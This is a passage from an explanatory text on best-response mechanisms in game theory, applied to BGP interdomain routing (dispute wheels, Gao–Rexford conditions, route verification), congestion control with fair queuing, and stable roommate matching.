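The proof also fails when two players deviate together, because player $i$'s limit may depend on eliminations that the other deviating player no longer makes. For example, the prisoner's dilemma has a clear outcome, but both players gain if they cooperate together, even though neither gains by cooperating alone.

If one elimination sequence satisfies the clear-outcome condition for every player at once, no group can deviate in a way that makes all its members strictly better off. Some member of the group is the first to discard a strategy in that sequence. Only players outside the group, who follow the rule, make the earlier eliminations, so play stays within the game that remains after them, where the equilibrium is already that member's best profile. Ferraioli and Penna's game has such a sequence, but the prisoner's dilemma does not.

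Levin and colleagues prove a stronger result for routing. If the networks' preferences meet certain conditions and networks can check the routes their neighbours announce, no coalition can get a better route for one member without leaving another member worse off. This includes the coalition of all networks, so the equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for some networks and worse for none.

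This definition of collusion is based only on each member's own route, so it does not cover side payments. In the game with strategies a and b, moving from (a, a) to (a, b) raises the players' combined payoff from 4 to 5, although player 2's payoff falls by 1. If player 1 paid 1.5 to player 2 for staying on b, both would end with 2.5.

### Payoffs that change

When payoffs change, play continues in a new base game, and if that game also has a clear outcome, obeying is again best. A player cannot profit by deviating in preparation for a change it expects, because the starting profile does not affect the final one. This assumes that play settles before the next change. Otherwise there is no final payoff, and the theorem, which is about final payoffs, does not apply.

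A change that a player causes by its own behaviour is a harder case. In Ferraioli and Penna's game, player 2 can keep playing "right", which lowers its own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 11. If player 1 can pay player 2 to switch, player 2 can hold out as a form of extortion, and it profits from any payment above 1. The theorem does not apply here because each player's payoff now depends on the bargain as well as on the final profile.

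### What kind of equilibrium this is

Ferraioli and Penna define incentive compatibility through a larger game, $G^*$, played over the base game. A strategy in $G^*$ is a rule for how a player responds after any history, and the payoffs are the protocol's final payoffs. The mechanism is incentive compatible when the profile where everyone best-responds is a pure Nash equilibrium of $G^*$.

The proof does not depend on what player $i$ believes about the others' payoffs or the schedule, so $i$ would have no reason to regret obeying even if it later learned both. Obeying is therefore an *ex post* equilibrium, which is stronger than an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

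The 2006 working paper places this equilibrium between two more familiar standards. An ordinary Nash equilibrium would require the unrealistic assumption that networks know one another's routing policies, while a dominant strategy would have to be best even when the others ignore the protocol. The equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that obeying remains best after any history, including one in which somebody has already disobeyed. This follows because the theorem works from every starting profile.

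A player still has to know that the base game has a clear outcome, but needs to know nothing else about the other players' payoffs. If the game might instead be the one with T and B, player 1 has reason to experiment.

### Reporting to a central computer

Economists usually study incentive compatibility in settings where participants report their preferences to a trusted centre that computes the outcome, so the only possible manipulation is a false report. In a distributed protocol the participants do the computing themselves, which gives them more ways to cheat. For example, the working paper considers networks that act on one set of preferences now and the opposite later, or that send contradictory messages to different neighbours.

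A central computer could also run the best-response mechanism for the players, using the payoffs they report. A player who lied would then best-respond to the wrong payoffs, which is one of the deviations the proof covers. Because the computer makes all the moves, no player can disobey during the process. Truthful reporting would therefore be best whatever the others reported, as long as their reports and the player's true payoffs formed a game with a clear outcome. The distributed version doesn't protect a player against others' disobedience in this way, but it needs no trusted computer and no player has to reveal all its payoffs.

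Neither version could work for all preferences. The working paper proves this for routing by extending the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Any incentive-compatible protocol that settles on routes for every combination of preferences, and has at least three possible outcomes, must be dictatorial, meaning that one particular network always gets its favourite route. This holds even with a trusted computer and unlimited computing time. Levin and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to study protocols such as BGP, which settle only for some combinations of preferences but can be incentive compatible when they do.

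## Internet routing as a best-response mechanism

The Internet consists of independently run networks called autonomous systems. Each belongs to an organisation, such as an Internet provider, a university or a company like Microsoft. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) reports about 75,000 of these networks, with nearly 500,000 links between them. Most pairs of networks have no direct link, so data usually crosses several networks, and each one decides where to send it next. They all use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to make these decisions.

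BGP finds routes to each destination separately. The destination announces itself to its neighbours. A neighbour that adopts this route adds its own name to the front and announces the longer route to its own neighbours, who can do the same. Each network repeatedly reads its neighbours' latest announcements, picks the neighbour whose route it prefers most, and announces its new route. Because an announcement lists every network on the route, a network can reject any route that already includes itself and would send data in a circle.

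A network's preferred route is often not the shortest. According to Kastanakis and colleagues, a router first compares a number called local preference, which the network's operator can set freely. It compares route lengths only to break a tie, and several further tie-breakers follow. An operator may use local preference to save money, improve performance, or keep traffic out of a particular country.

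### A choice of next hop

The base game for routing has one fixed destination, *d*, and its players are the other networks, called *nodes* from here on. A node's strategy is its choice of *next hop*, the neighbour to which it sends its traffic. The rest of the route depends on the next hops that other nodes choose. A node's payoff is the value it places on the resulting route, or 0 if its traffic never reaches *d*. A node best-responds by picking the best of the routes its neighbours currently have, as BGP specifies.

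At a pure Nash equilibrium, every node has the best route that the others' choices allow. Since each node has only one next hop, routes that meet never split again, so they form a tree rooted at *d*, called a *stable routing tree*. Levin and colleagues assume that a node is never indifferent between routes through different neighbours, so this game needs no separate tie-breaking rule.

The smallest interesting network has two nodes, each with a direct link to *d* and a link to the other. Write 12d for the route from node 1 through node 2 to *d*. Node 1 prefers 12d to its direct route 1d, and node 2 prefers 21d to 2d. If a first choice is worth 2 and a direct route 1, the game looks like this:

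| | Node 2: direct | Node 2: through 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Node 1: direct** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Node 1: through 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call this network DISAGREE. It has two stable trees, since either node can route through the other as long as the other goes direct. If both start with their direct links and take turns, the first to move gets its first choice. If they move at the same time, each sends its traffic to the other and neither reaches *d*. Each then receives an announcement whose path includes itself, rejects it and returns to its direct link. They can repeat this cycle forever, like the radio devices in the coordination game.

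Now put three nodes in a circle, each with its own link to *d*. The slides of the University of Washington's *Stable Paths Problem* lecture give these rankings, and no node accepts any other route:

| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12d | 1d |
| 2 | 23d | 2d |
| 3 | 31d | 3d |

This network has no stable tree. In a stable tree, each node would route directly exactly when the next node around the circle did not, so direct and indirect nodes would have to alternate, which is impossible with three nodes. Two nodes can alternate in two ways, which are the two stable trees of DISAGREE.

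BGP therefore never settles here, even if only one node moves at a time. Suppose node 1 routes through node 2, and the other two route directly to d. Because node 3 routes directly, node 2 switches to 23d. Node 1 can no longer use 12d, so it returns to 1d. Node 3 then switches to 31d, which removes node 2's route through 3. After six moves in all, the three nodes are back on their original routes.

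Such trouble is hard to test for in advance. Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a stable tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases, even when every node's preferences are known. Levin and colleagues show that if the nodes keep their preferences private, the number of bits they must exchange to decide this grows exponentially with the number of nodes. A single link failure can also leave a network with no stable tree, as Griffin and colleagues show with an example that had exactly one before the failure.

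### Dispute wheels

Both troublesome networks contain a circle of nodes that would each rather go through the next one than use a route of their own. Griffin and colleagues call this pattern a *dispute wheel*. Formally, it consists of nodes $u_0, \dots, u_{k-1}$, where each $u_i$ has a route $Q_i$ to *d* (a spoke of the wheel) and a path $R_i$ to the next node $u_{i+1}$ (a piece of the rim), such that

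$$v_i(R_i Q_{i+1}) \geq v_i(Q_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is the value node $u_i$ places on a route, and $R_iQ_{i+1}$ means following $R_i$ and then $Q_{i+1}$. The numbering wraps around, so $u_k$ is $u_0$. In the three-node network, the spokes are the direct links and the rim is the circle through nodes 1, 2 and 3.

Without a dispute wheel, elimination solves the game. A network with four nodes, which Griffin and colleagues call GOOD GADGET, illustrates how:

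| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13d | 1d |
| 2 | 21d | 2d |
| 3 | 3d | none |
| 4 | 43d | 42d |

Node 3 has only one route, 3d, so node 1 can guarantee itself 13d, which it prefers to its direct route, by choosing node 3 as its next hop. Node 1's other next hops are never-best-responses, so it discards them. Node 2 prefers 21d, but that route is available only if node 1 goes direct, so node 2 is left with 2d. Node 4 can guarantee itself 43d for the same reason as node 1.

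The general argument uses the same search. Arnosti's summary of the 2011 version is roughly as follows. The search starts at any node that still has more than one next hop and finds that node's favourite among the routes that remain possible. If a later node on that route would prefer a different one, the search moves to that node and repeats the step. There are finitely many nodes, so the search either stops or returns to a node it has already visited. If it returns, the nodes it visited in between form a dispute wheel, because each prefers a route through the next node to the route it would have to use for the previous node to get its favourite.

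If there is no dispute wheel, the search must therefore stop at a route where every later node already likes the rest of the route best. On this route, every node after the undecided node closest to *d* has only one next hop left, so that undecided node is guaranteed its favourite remaining route if it picks the next node on the route. Any other neighbour gives it a worse route, so it can discard the others. The search then begins again among the nodes that are still undecided.

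Each search permanently settles one node. With *n* nodes, the elimination takes at most *n* steps, so by the convergence theorem BGP reaches the stable tree within *n* rounds. In GOOD GADGET two rounds are enough, because nodes 1 and 4 settle in the first and node 2 by the second. Nine years earlier, Griffin and colleagues had used a similar procedure, growing the tree outwards from *d*, and proved that it gets stuck only if there is a dispute wheel. Their convergence proof also allows for queued messages, provided all of them eventually arrive, in order.

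The incentive condition takes little extra work to show. When a node discards its other next hops, its final route is already the best one left for it, as a clear outcome requires. The same elimination sequence works for every node, so no group of nodes can all gain by choosing different next hops.

If a network has no dispute wheel, BGP also converges after links fail. A failure only removes routes, and removing routes cannot create a dispute wheel, so BGP reaches the stable tree of the remaining network. Adding a route, however, can prevent convergence. If node 3 in GOOD GADGET also accepts the route 342d and ranks it above 3d, the stable tree stays the same, but Griffin and colleagues show that BGP may oscillate forever without reaching it.

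Some dispute wheels are harmless. Suppose both nodes in DISAGREE get a link to a third node that always routes directly to the destination, and both prefer the route through it to all others. Their second and third choices still form a dispute wheel, but each node is sure to get its first choice, so BGP always converges. The absence of a wheel is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Levin and colleagues list finding a necessary and sufficient condition as an open problem. *Dynamics on Games* (2019) gives a partial answer using a narrower pattern, the strong dispute wheel. Its absence is necessary to guarantee convergence even when nodes need not best-respond or take fair turns, and is also sufficient if each node cares only about its next hop.

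### Who pays whom

If every node preferred lower-cost routes and every link had a positive cost, there could be no dispute wheel. For each node on a wheel, the rim segment $R_i$ followed by the next node's spoke $Q_{i+1}$ would have to cost no more than the node's own spoke $Q_i$, so $c(R_i) + c(Q_{i+1}) \leq c(Q_i)$, where $c$ is the cost. When these inequalities are summed around the wheel, the spokes cancel and the rim is left with a total cost of zero or less, which contradicts the positive link costs. Griffin and colleagues use this argument to show that choosing routes by cost is safe. But networks do not choose routes this way, so the Internet's stability needs another explanation.

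Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford proposed one based on business contracts. Two neighbouring networks are either customer and provider, in which case the customer pays the provider to carry its traffic, or *peers*, which carry traffic between their respective customers for free. Levin and colleagues state the Gao–Rexford conditions in their 2006 working paper:

- Hierarchy: no network is indirectly its own provider, through a chain of customers and providers.
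- Preference: a network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers, and routes through its peers to routes through its providers.
- Export: a network announces routes through its peers and providers only to its customers. It announces routes through its customers to everyone.

All three make commercial sense. A network earns money on traffic it sends through a customer and pays for traffic it sends through a provider. It has no reason to carry traffic between two neighbours when neither is paying.

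The conditions rule out the dispute in DISAGREE. Of any two neighbours, at least one is the other's peer or provider, so let node 2 be a peer or provider of node 1. Node 2 can use the route 21d only if node 1 announces its direct route, 1d, to node 2. The export condition allows this only if *d* is a customer of node 1. In that case, the preference condition makes node 1 prefer 1d to any route through node 2, so there is no dispute.

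Excluding the three-node network also requires the hierarchy condition, which bans circular contracts. Without it, node 2 could be a customer of node 1, node 3 of node 2, and node 1 of node 3, with *d* a customer of all three. Every node would then be choosing among its customers and could rank them as in the table. Griffin, Gao and Rexford proved in 2001 that the three conditions together exclude every dispute wheel.

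Part of their appeal is that each network can follow the preference and export conditions without telling anyone its policies. Griffin and colleagues considered two other approaches, and both have serious drawbacks. A program could check everyone's policies for conflicts, but networks rarely publish them in full and the computation is hard. Routers could instead suppress routes that keep changing, but this only makes an oscillation run "in slow motion". Cittadini, Di Battista and colleagues, in *Assigning AS Relationships to Satisfy the Gao-Rexford Conditions*, call compliance with the conditions "perhaps the most realistic explanation" of why Internet routing is stable. (The explanation assumes accurate best-responding, since Ferraioli and Penna show that rare mistakes can stop some networks that satisfy the conditions from settling.)

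### Do real networks follow the conditions?

A 2003 study by Feng Wang and Lixin Gao found that over 99% of local preference settings ranked routes through customers first, then peers, then providers. Kastanakis and colleagues repeated the study with 2023 data and found that an average of 83% followed this order, ranging from 39% to 99% across networks. Most of the deviation came from peer routes, only 59% of which had a preference value between those of customer and provider routes. Comcast gave customer and peer routes the same value, and Swisscom gave peer and provider routes the same value.

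These numbers come from just ten networks. The researchers found 76 with a suitable public server, but 52 of those were offline and 14 did not show local preference. The fit was much better in the policies that 32 networks had documented in public registries, with 26 following the order completely and the lowest at 83%. But registry entries are only documentation, and the routers may behave differently.

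It is unclear how worrying the drop from 99% to 83% is for convergence. Gao and Rexford's original conditions did not require networks to prefer peers to providers, so Swisscom's policy is compatible with them. Comcast's is not, because even the original conditions require networks to prefer customers. But breaking the conditions doesn't by itself create a dispute wheel, which needs a circle of nodes with conflicting preferences. The drop is better read as a sign that the standard explanation covers less of the Internet than it did in 2003. Over the same twenty years, the share of links between peers rose from 19% to 69%, and the model fits peer links worst.

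Networks still set preferences by type of neighbour in other ways. In *R&E Routing Policy*, Luckie, Wallace and colleagues (2025) measured how networks choose between research-and-education routes and ordinary commercial ones. Only about 8–9% of networks appeared to give both the same local preference. This suggests that operators seldom leave such choices to route length, though we can learn little from it about customers and peers.

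### A lie that pays

In the 2011 game, a node can only choose a next hop, and the other nodes respond to the actual routes that result. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) uses the same kind of routing model, in which every node can see every other node's next hop, and contrasts it with models where nodes must rely on announcements. Nodes in real BGP rely on announcements, which can be false.

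Levin and colleagues show that this matters. Their example has nodes 1, 2 and *m*, and there is no link between *m* and *d*:

| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12d | 1d |
| 2 | 2md | 2d |
| *m* | m1d | m12d |

Node 2 prefers to reach *d* through *m*, but no such route exists, so it uses its direct route. Node 1 then gets its first choice, 12d, and *m* gets its second choice, m12d. These routes form the only stable tree, and the network has no dispute wheel.

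Now suppose *m* keeps telling node 2 that it has a direct route to *d*. Node 2 responds by sending its traffic to *m*. Node 1 prefers its direct link to the route 12md, so it switches to that link, and *m* gets its first choice, m1d. Node 2's traffic then travels from *m* to node 1 to *d*, a route that node 2 ranks below the direct link it gave up. The 2006 working paper shows that the same manipulation works within the Gao–Rexford conditions if *m* claims that *d* is its customer.

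The elimination argument fails here because it depends on node 2 knowing which routes exist. In the true game, node 2 can safely discard *m* as a next hop. The lie restores that option and creates a dispute wheel. If the link from *m* to *d* existed, *m* would prefer to route through node 1, node 1 through node 2, and node 2 through *m*. In the 2011 game, *m* cannot produce this effect, since none of its next hops would give node 2 the route 2md. The two results are consistent because the 2011 theorem concerns nodes that can choose their next hops strategically but can't lie about where the traffic goes.

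### Checking the announcements

As a remedy, Levin and colleagues propose *route verification*: a node can check whether an announced route is available to the neighbour announcing it, and ignores the announcement if not. They prove that following BGP is incentive compatible if there is route verification and no dispute wheel.

Under route verification, a node can still misbehave in many ways. For example, it can hide routes from some neighbours, or announce one available route while using another. The proof has to show that none of this benefits the node. It compares the stable tree *T* with the outcome *M* that a successful manipulator would bring about.

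Since the manipulator prefers its route in *M*, that route cannot have been available in *T*, so some node further along it must have had a different route in *T*. The nodes after the last such node, the one closest to *d*, do the same thing in both outcomes. That node could therefore have kept its *M* route in *T*, so it must have preferred its *T* route. That *T* route was not available in *M*, so some node along it prefers its *M* route. Repeating the argument, alternating between *M* and *T*, must eventually lead back to an earlier node, and the nodes in between form a dispute wheel. Route verification ensures that all the routes on this wheel exist. In the example above, the wheel includes the fictitious link from *m* to *d*, which is how the lie could succeed in a network without a real dispute wheel.

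In practice, operators have mostly adopted a weaker check, route origin validation, which compares the last network on a route with a signed record of who may announce those addresses. By 2025 such records covered more than half of the routes in the global routing table. This check would not detect *m*'s lie, because the route *m* announces does end at *d*. BGPsec, a 2017 standard in which every network signs the route before passing it on, would detect the lie, but hardly anyone used it. A newer type of signed record, in which a network lists its own providers, would also contradict *m*'s claim to be the provider of *d*, but it was only just coming into use at the end of 2025.

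Levin and colleagues argue that BGP works reasonably well even without verification, because lying successfully is difficult. The liar has to know a lot about other networks' preferences and links, and stop anyone from tracing where the traffic really goes. Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues are less confident in *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (2008), because tracing a route from network to network is error-prone even when nobody is cheating, and a careful liar can limit its lies to places where it has a good idea who will hear them.

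### When neighbours agree

There was an earlier way to make BGP incentive compatible, which restricts preferences instead of checking announcements. Joan Feigenbaum, Vijay Ramachandran and Michael Schapira assumed *policy consistency*, meaning that neighbours never disagree about which of two routes is better. If node *b* likes route *bPd* at least as much as *bRd*, and neither passes through its neighbour *a*, then *a* must like *abPd* at least as much as *abRd*:

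$$v_b(bPd) \geq v_b(bRd) \;\Rightarrow\; v_a(abPd) \geq v_a(abRd).$$

The original protocol used payments between networks. Researchers later noticed that the result implied plain BGP was enough, as long as there was also no dispute wheel.

The lie in the last example depends on a violation of policy consistency. Node 2 prefers 2md to 2d, but its neighbour, node 1, prefers 12d to 12md, so *m* can drive node 1 away from node 2 by offering node 2 a route that looks better. If node 1 had also preferred the route through *m*, it would have stayed with node 2.

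Shortest-path routing satisfies policy consistency, but the Gao–Rexford conditions don't imply it. Two neighbours may have different customers and providers, so there is little reason to expect them to rank routes the same way. Levin and colleagues call policy consistency "a very severe restriction", and the main advance of their theorem is that it doesn't require this condition.

### Networks that want traffic

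All of these results assume that a node's preferences depend only on where its own traffic goes. Goldberg and colleagues object that network operators also care about the traffic they receive. A provider earns more when its customers send traffic through it, and a malicious operator might want traffic in order to read it.

There is good evidence that networks try to influence their incoming traffic. Kastanakis and colleagues studied selective announcement, where a network announces some of its addresses to only some of its providers to control which links its incoming traffic uses. For AT&T, 28% of the address blocks belonging to its direct and indirect customers reached it through a peer or provider instead of a customer, which is the sign of selective announcement. For Swisscom the figure was 69%, though several of the 21 networks examined had no such blocks.

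When nodes also care about incoming traffic, route verification no longer removes the incentive to lie. In Goldberg and colleagues' counterexample, *m* has two routes to *d*. It prefers m1d to md, and it also wants to carry traffic from its customer *c*. Node *c* prefers cmd, then its direct route cd, then cm1d. If *m* honestly announces m1d, *c* uses cd. If *m* announces md while using m1d, *c* sends its traffic through *m*, so *m* gets both its preferred route and *c*'s traffic. The announcement passes verification because md is available to *m*. Levin and colleagues' theorem allowed for this kind of lie, but there it was harmless because *m* had nothing to gain from attracting *c*.

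In fact, the trouble starts before anybody lies. Suppose *m* values m1d at 2, md at 1 and the traffic from *c* at 10, while *c* values its three routes at 3, 2 and 1. If the nodes can only choose next hops, the game is:

| | *c*: through *m* | *c*: direct |
|---|---|---|
| ***m*: through 1** | 12, 1 | 2, 2 |
| ***m*: direct** | 11, 3 | 1, 2 |

*m* always earns 1 more by going through node 1, so best-responding leads to the top right cell, where *m* earns 2. If *m* keeps going direct instead, *c* sends its traffic to *m*, and *m* earns 11. Player 1 likewise gained by refusing to best-respond in the game with strategies T and B. The game is still NBR-solvable but no longer has a clear outcome, so the incentive half of the 2011 theorem doesn't apply to networks that care about incoming traffic, even if they are completely honest.

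Goldberg and colleagues ask only when a network has no reason to lie about its route, so they do not object if *m* goes direct, since its announcements then match its actual route. They find two sets of conditions that remove the reason to lie when a network cares about how much traffic it attracts and from whom, but not about how that traffic arrives. Both sets assume no dispute wheel. The first combines route verification with policy consistency and a rule that a network which announces a route to a neighbour must also announce to that neighbour every route it ranks at least as high. The second does not need verification, but networks must choose routes purely by next hop and must announce either all their routes to a given neighbour or none.

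Neither set is realistic. Policy consistency was the restriction that Levin and colleagues worked to remove, and the all-or-nothing rule often conflicts with the Gao–Rexford export condition, which requires networks to announce some routes to their peers and withhold others. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that rules that govern only announcements are unlikely to remove the incentive to lie. The alternative is to monitor where traffic goes, which is difficult because the test traffic has to look like ordinary traffic and every network along the route has to take part.

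Self-interest may also prevent convergence. Levin and colleagues argued in 2006 that assuming the export condition was unnecessary, because self-interested networks would follow it anyway if the hierarchy and preference conditions held. Goldberg and colleagues treat the choice of what to announce as part of a network's strategy, and report that in some networks a single node that breaks the export condition can make BGP oscillate forever.

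## Congestion control, matching and cost sharing

Elimination in the routing game starts with a node that can get its best remaining route whatever the undecided nodes do. The three other applications in *Best-Response Mechanisms* also depend on players having a guarantee that holds whatever the others do, but its source differs in each application.

### Senders that share a link

A computer sending data over the Internet doesn't know how much spare capacity the links on its route have. If senders go too fast, queues build up in the routers, which then drop data. TCP makes a sender speed up while its data arrives and slow down when some goes missing. In *Incentive compatibility and dynamics of congestion control*, Godfrey, Schapira and colleagues (2010) asked when such a scheme can avoid wasting capacity and be in each sender's interest to follow.

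The 2011 paper bases its game on that work. The players are *flows*, each a stream of data that follows a fixed route. Flow $i$ chooses a sending rate between 0 and a maximum $M_i$. Its payoff is its *throughput*, the rate at which its data reaches the far end once traffic through the routers is steady. Routers are not players, but they apply one of two rules when a link $e$ has too little capacity $c_e$ for everyone:

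- Strict priority: the link ranks the flows. The top flow gets as much as it can use, the second gets as much as it can use of the rest, and so on.
- Weighted fair queuing: flow $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a guaranteed share $c_e w_i / \sum_j w_j$, where the sum covers all flows on the link. Capacity that a flow leaves unused goes to the others. If all the weights are equal, this is plain *fair queuing*.

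For example, suppose link A has a capacity of 6 and carries flows 1, 2 and 3. Flow 1 then crosses link B, which has a capacity of 10 and also carries flow 4. Rates are whole numbers up to 10, and both links use fair queuing.

In Arnosti's summary, the elimination for this rule starts at the link with the smallest guaranteed share per flow. This is link A, which guarantees 6/3 = 2, while link B guarantees 10/2 = 5. Each of flows 1, 2 and 3 can get 2 through A whatever the others send, and flow 1 can also get its 2 through B. Sending 2 therefore delivers more than sending any lower rate, so a rate below 2 is never a best response.

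The three flows can't discard higher rates yet, because flow 1 could get 6 through if flows 2 and 3 sent nothing. But once all three have discarded rates below 2, each uses its full share of A, so none can get more than 2.

Flows 1, 2 and 3 each now get the same throughput at every rate from 2 to 10, so the game needs a tie-breaking rule. If each flow prefers the lowest of its equally good rates, all three discard every rate above 2. Flow 1 then uses 2 of the 10 units on link B, which leaves 8 for flow 4. Flow 4 discards rates below 8 because they deliver less and rates above 8 because of the tie-breaking rule. The throughputs are 2, 2, 2 and 8.

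Here is how the sending rates change if all four flows start at 0 and update together:

| Round | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Flow 3 | Flow 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the first round, the network is empty, so each flow sends as much as it can. In the second, flows 1 to 3 cut back to a rate of 2 units, because only that much of their data gets through A.

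In larger networks, the elimination subtracts the settled flows' rates from each link's capacity, recalculates the shares and moves to the link whose share is now smallest. Arnosti gives a bound of one round per flow. The flows that settle at a link can all discard rates in the same round, so each link takes two rounds, one for the low rates and one for the high ones. A link with only one flow left needs just one round.

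The game also has a clear outcome, but each flow needs its own elimination sequence. If flow 1 discarded its low rates first, it would do so in the full game, where it can get up to 6. In flow 1's own sequence, flows 2 and 3 discard their low rates first. Flow 1 can then get at most 2, its equilibrium payoff, and can't gain by flooding the link because fair queuing protects the others' shares.

### What the tie-breaking rule protects

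Flow 1 gets the same throughput whether it sends 2 or 10, but its choice may affect other flows. Suppose it crosses link B before link A, and all flows break ties in favour of the highest rate. Flows 1 and 4 then both send 10 into B, which gives each of them 5. Link A lets through only 2 of flow 1's 5 units and drops the other 3, so flow 4 gets 5 when it could have had 8 if flow 1 had sent only 2.

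If flows prefer the lowest rate instead, flow 1 sends 2 and flow 4 gets its 8. Godfrey and colleagues propose a family of protocols, Probing Increase Educated Decrease (PIED), that builds in this preference. A sender raises its rate until data goes missing, then drops to the rate that is getting through. It can find its best response by watching its own throughput, without knowing how fast others are sending.

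The incentive result here guarantees only that a sender gains nothing by flooding the network. The sender may lose nothing either, so the theorem doesn't rule out harm to flow 4 from a careless or malicious neighbour.

### Why links have to agree

Under strict priority, elimination follows the ranking. If both links in the original example rank the flows 1, 2, 3, 4, flow 1 settles first and gets 6 units, flows 2 and 3 get nothing, and flow 4 gets the remaining 4 units of link B. This allocation is very unequal, but the single elimination sequence gives every flow a clear outcome, so no group of flows can all gain by deviating together.

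The theorem requires *coordinated* priorities or weights. The simplest way is for all links to use the same ranking, or for each flow to have the same weight at every link.

Two links are enough to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose links X and Y each have a capacity of 10. Flow 1 crosses X and then Y, while flow 2 crosses Y and then X. X gives priority to flow 1 and Y gives priority to flow 2. Each flow passes easily through its first link, but at its second it gets only what the other leaves. If the sending rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, flow 1's throughput is

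$$\min(r_1,\; 10 - r_2),$$

and flow 2's is the same with the numbers swapped. Flow 1's best response is to send $10 - r_2$, so every pair of rates that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium. Neither flow can rule out any rate, because each is best against something. If both start at 10 and always move together, they drop to 0, return to 10 and continue forever.

A flow can also gain by disobeying. Suppose both flows are sending 5 and flow 1 raises its rate to 10. Its throughput stays at 5 at first, but flow 2 gets nothing through X. No rate would get flow 2 any throughput, so it follows the tie-breaking rule and sends 0, and flow 1 ends with the full 10.

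Weights can cause the same problem. If flow 1 has nine times flow 2's weight on X and one ninth of it on Y, each flow is guaranteed 1 unit, but every split from (1, 9) to (9, 1) is an equilibrium. The argument for fair queuing fails here because a large guaranteed share on one link does not ensure the flow a large share on the next.

Godfrey and colleagues found that feedback between routers can produce complex dynamics even when senders never change their rates. If a network has more than one steady allocation, Jaggard and colleagues' result for games with several equilibria applies, and the traffic can oscillate forever. A flow's throughput in such a network may not be well defined.

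### How far this is from the real TCP

Classic TCP adds a fixed amount to the sending rate while data is arriving and cuts the rate sharply after a loss. CUBIC, the version most computers now use, raises the rate along a curve instead. Neither rule is a best response to anything in particular. Most routers also don't enforce fair shares. They typically put all flows in one queue and drop data when the queue is full, so a flow's share of a busy link depends roughly on how much it sends.

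Suppose link A worked this way, with throughput exactly proportional to the sending rate. If flows 2 and 3 send 2 units each and flow 1 sends 10, flow 1 gets $6 \times 10/14 \approx 4.3$ units and the others get about 0.9 each. Flow 1 has more than doubled its throughput at their expense by raising its rate.

Best-responding would still converge on this link. All three flows would end up sending 10, and none could gain by sending less. Each would get 2, as under fair queuing, but 24 of the 30 units sent would be lost. In a larger network, those lost units might already have used capacity on earlier links. Ordinary queues therefore lack a good equilibrium, which fair queuing provides.

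In practice, TCP depends on senders limiting their own rates. Godfrey's lecture slides, *Congestion Control in the Network* (2017), list among TCP's faults that "TCP assumes everyone is running TCP!" According to slides from the University of Washington, a sender gets a bigger share of the bandwidth if it cuts back more slowly after losses or speeds up faster. The slides mention the many "accelerators" that exploit this, and suggest enforcing good behaviour at the router as one solution. Shenker had already argued in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that the result of selfish sending depends crucially on how switches serve the traffic.

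The Internet has instead relied on a convention that new congestion-control algorithms should be "TCP-friendly", meaning roughly that they shouldn't take more bandwidth than a TCP flow would under the same conditions. Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet*, thought it increasingly likely that some senders would ignore this convention, which could make bandwidth shares very unequal. Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify have used BBR, which isn't TCP-friendly, for significant parts of their traffic.

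Fair queuing would remove the need for the convention, but it requires routers to handle each flow separately. Godfrey and colleagues partly ruled out a less demanding solution by proving that no queuing policy satisfying a certain "locality" condition can guarantee both efficiency and incentive compatibility.

The model also leaves out delay. Low delay may matter more than a high rate for a video call, and a sender with that preference might not best-respond as the game assumes. The 2011 result is best read as a design for a better-behaved TCP on better-equipped routers, not as an explanation of why today's TCP works.

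### Finding a roommate

In the *stable roommates* problem, students pair up to share rooms. Each has a private, strict ranking of the others and would rather share with anyone than have no roommate. A pairing is *stable* if no two students prefer each other to their assigned partners. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012), in its background to that year's economics prize, explains the same idea with workers and firms. If a worker and a firm prefer each other to their current partners, they have missed a trade that would benefit both. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced this definition of stability in 1962.

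In the game, each student proposes to one other student. Write $\alpha_i(j)$ for the value that student $i$ places on student $j$, with higher numbers for students $i$ likes more. According to Arnosti's summary, a student who proposes to $j$ receives

$$u_i(s) = \begin{cases} \alpha_i(j) & \text{if nobody whom } j \text{ likes more also proposes to } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A student best-responds by proposing to the best person who wouldn't turn them down for a current rival. The payoff doesn't require $j$ to propose back, which matters in one of the examples below.

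Elimination works if there is no *preference cycle*, a ring of three or more students in which each prefers the next student to the previous one. Suppose we start with any student and repeatedly move to the current student's favourite. There are finitely many students, so we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a loop. A loop of three or more students would be a preference cycle, since each student on it likes the next one best. The loop must therefore contain exactly two students, who are each other's favourites.

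Each of these two can be sure of matching with the other by proposing, so both discard all their other proposals. Nobody else can now match with either of them, so the search repeats among the remaining students and finds two who rank each other first among those left. Each search matches one pair, so $n$ students need at most $n/2$ rounds if $n$ is even. If $n$ is odd, one student is left over and gets 0 from every proposal, so a tie-breaking rule has to choose that student's proposal.

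By the time a student first discards proposals, their final partner is the best one they can still get. The same elimination sequence works for everyone, so here too no group can deviate and make all its members better off.

### Two cases without cycles

The 2011 paper covers two kinds of preferences that exclude cycles. In the first, each hospital has one place for an intern, and all the hospitals rank the interns identically, perhaps by exam results. In a preference cycle, interns and hospitals would alternate, and each hospital would prefer the next intern to the previous one. Each intern would then rank above the previous one all the way around the cycle, which is impossible. Elimination can follow the shared ranking. The top intern gets their favourite hospital, the second gets their favourite of the rest, and so on.

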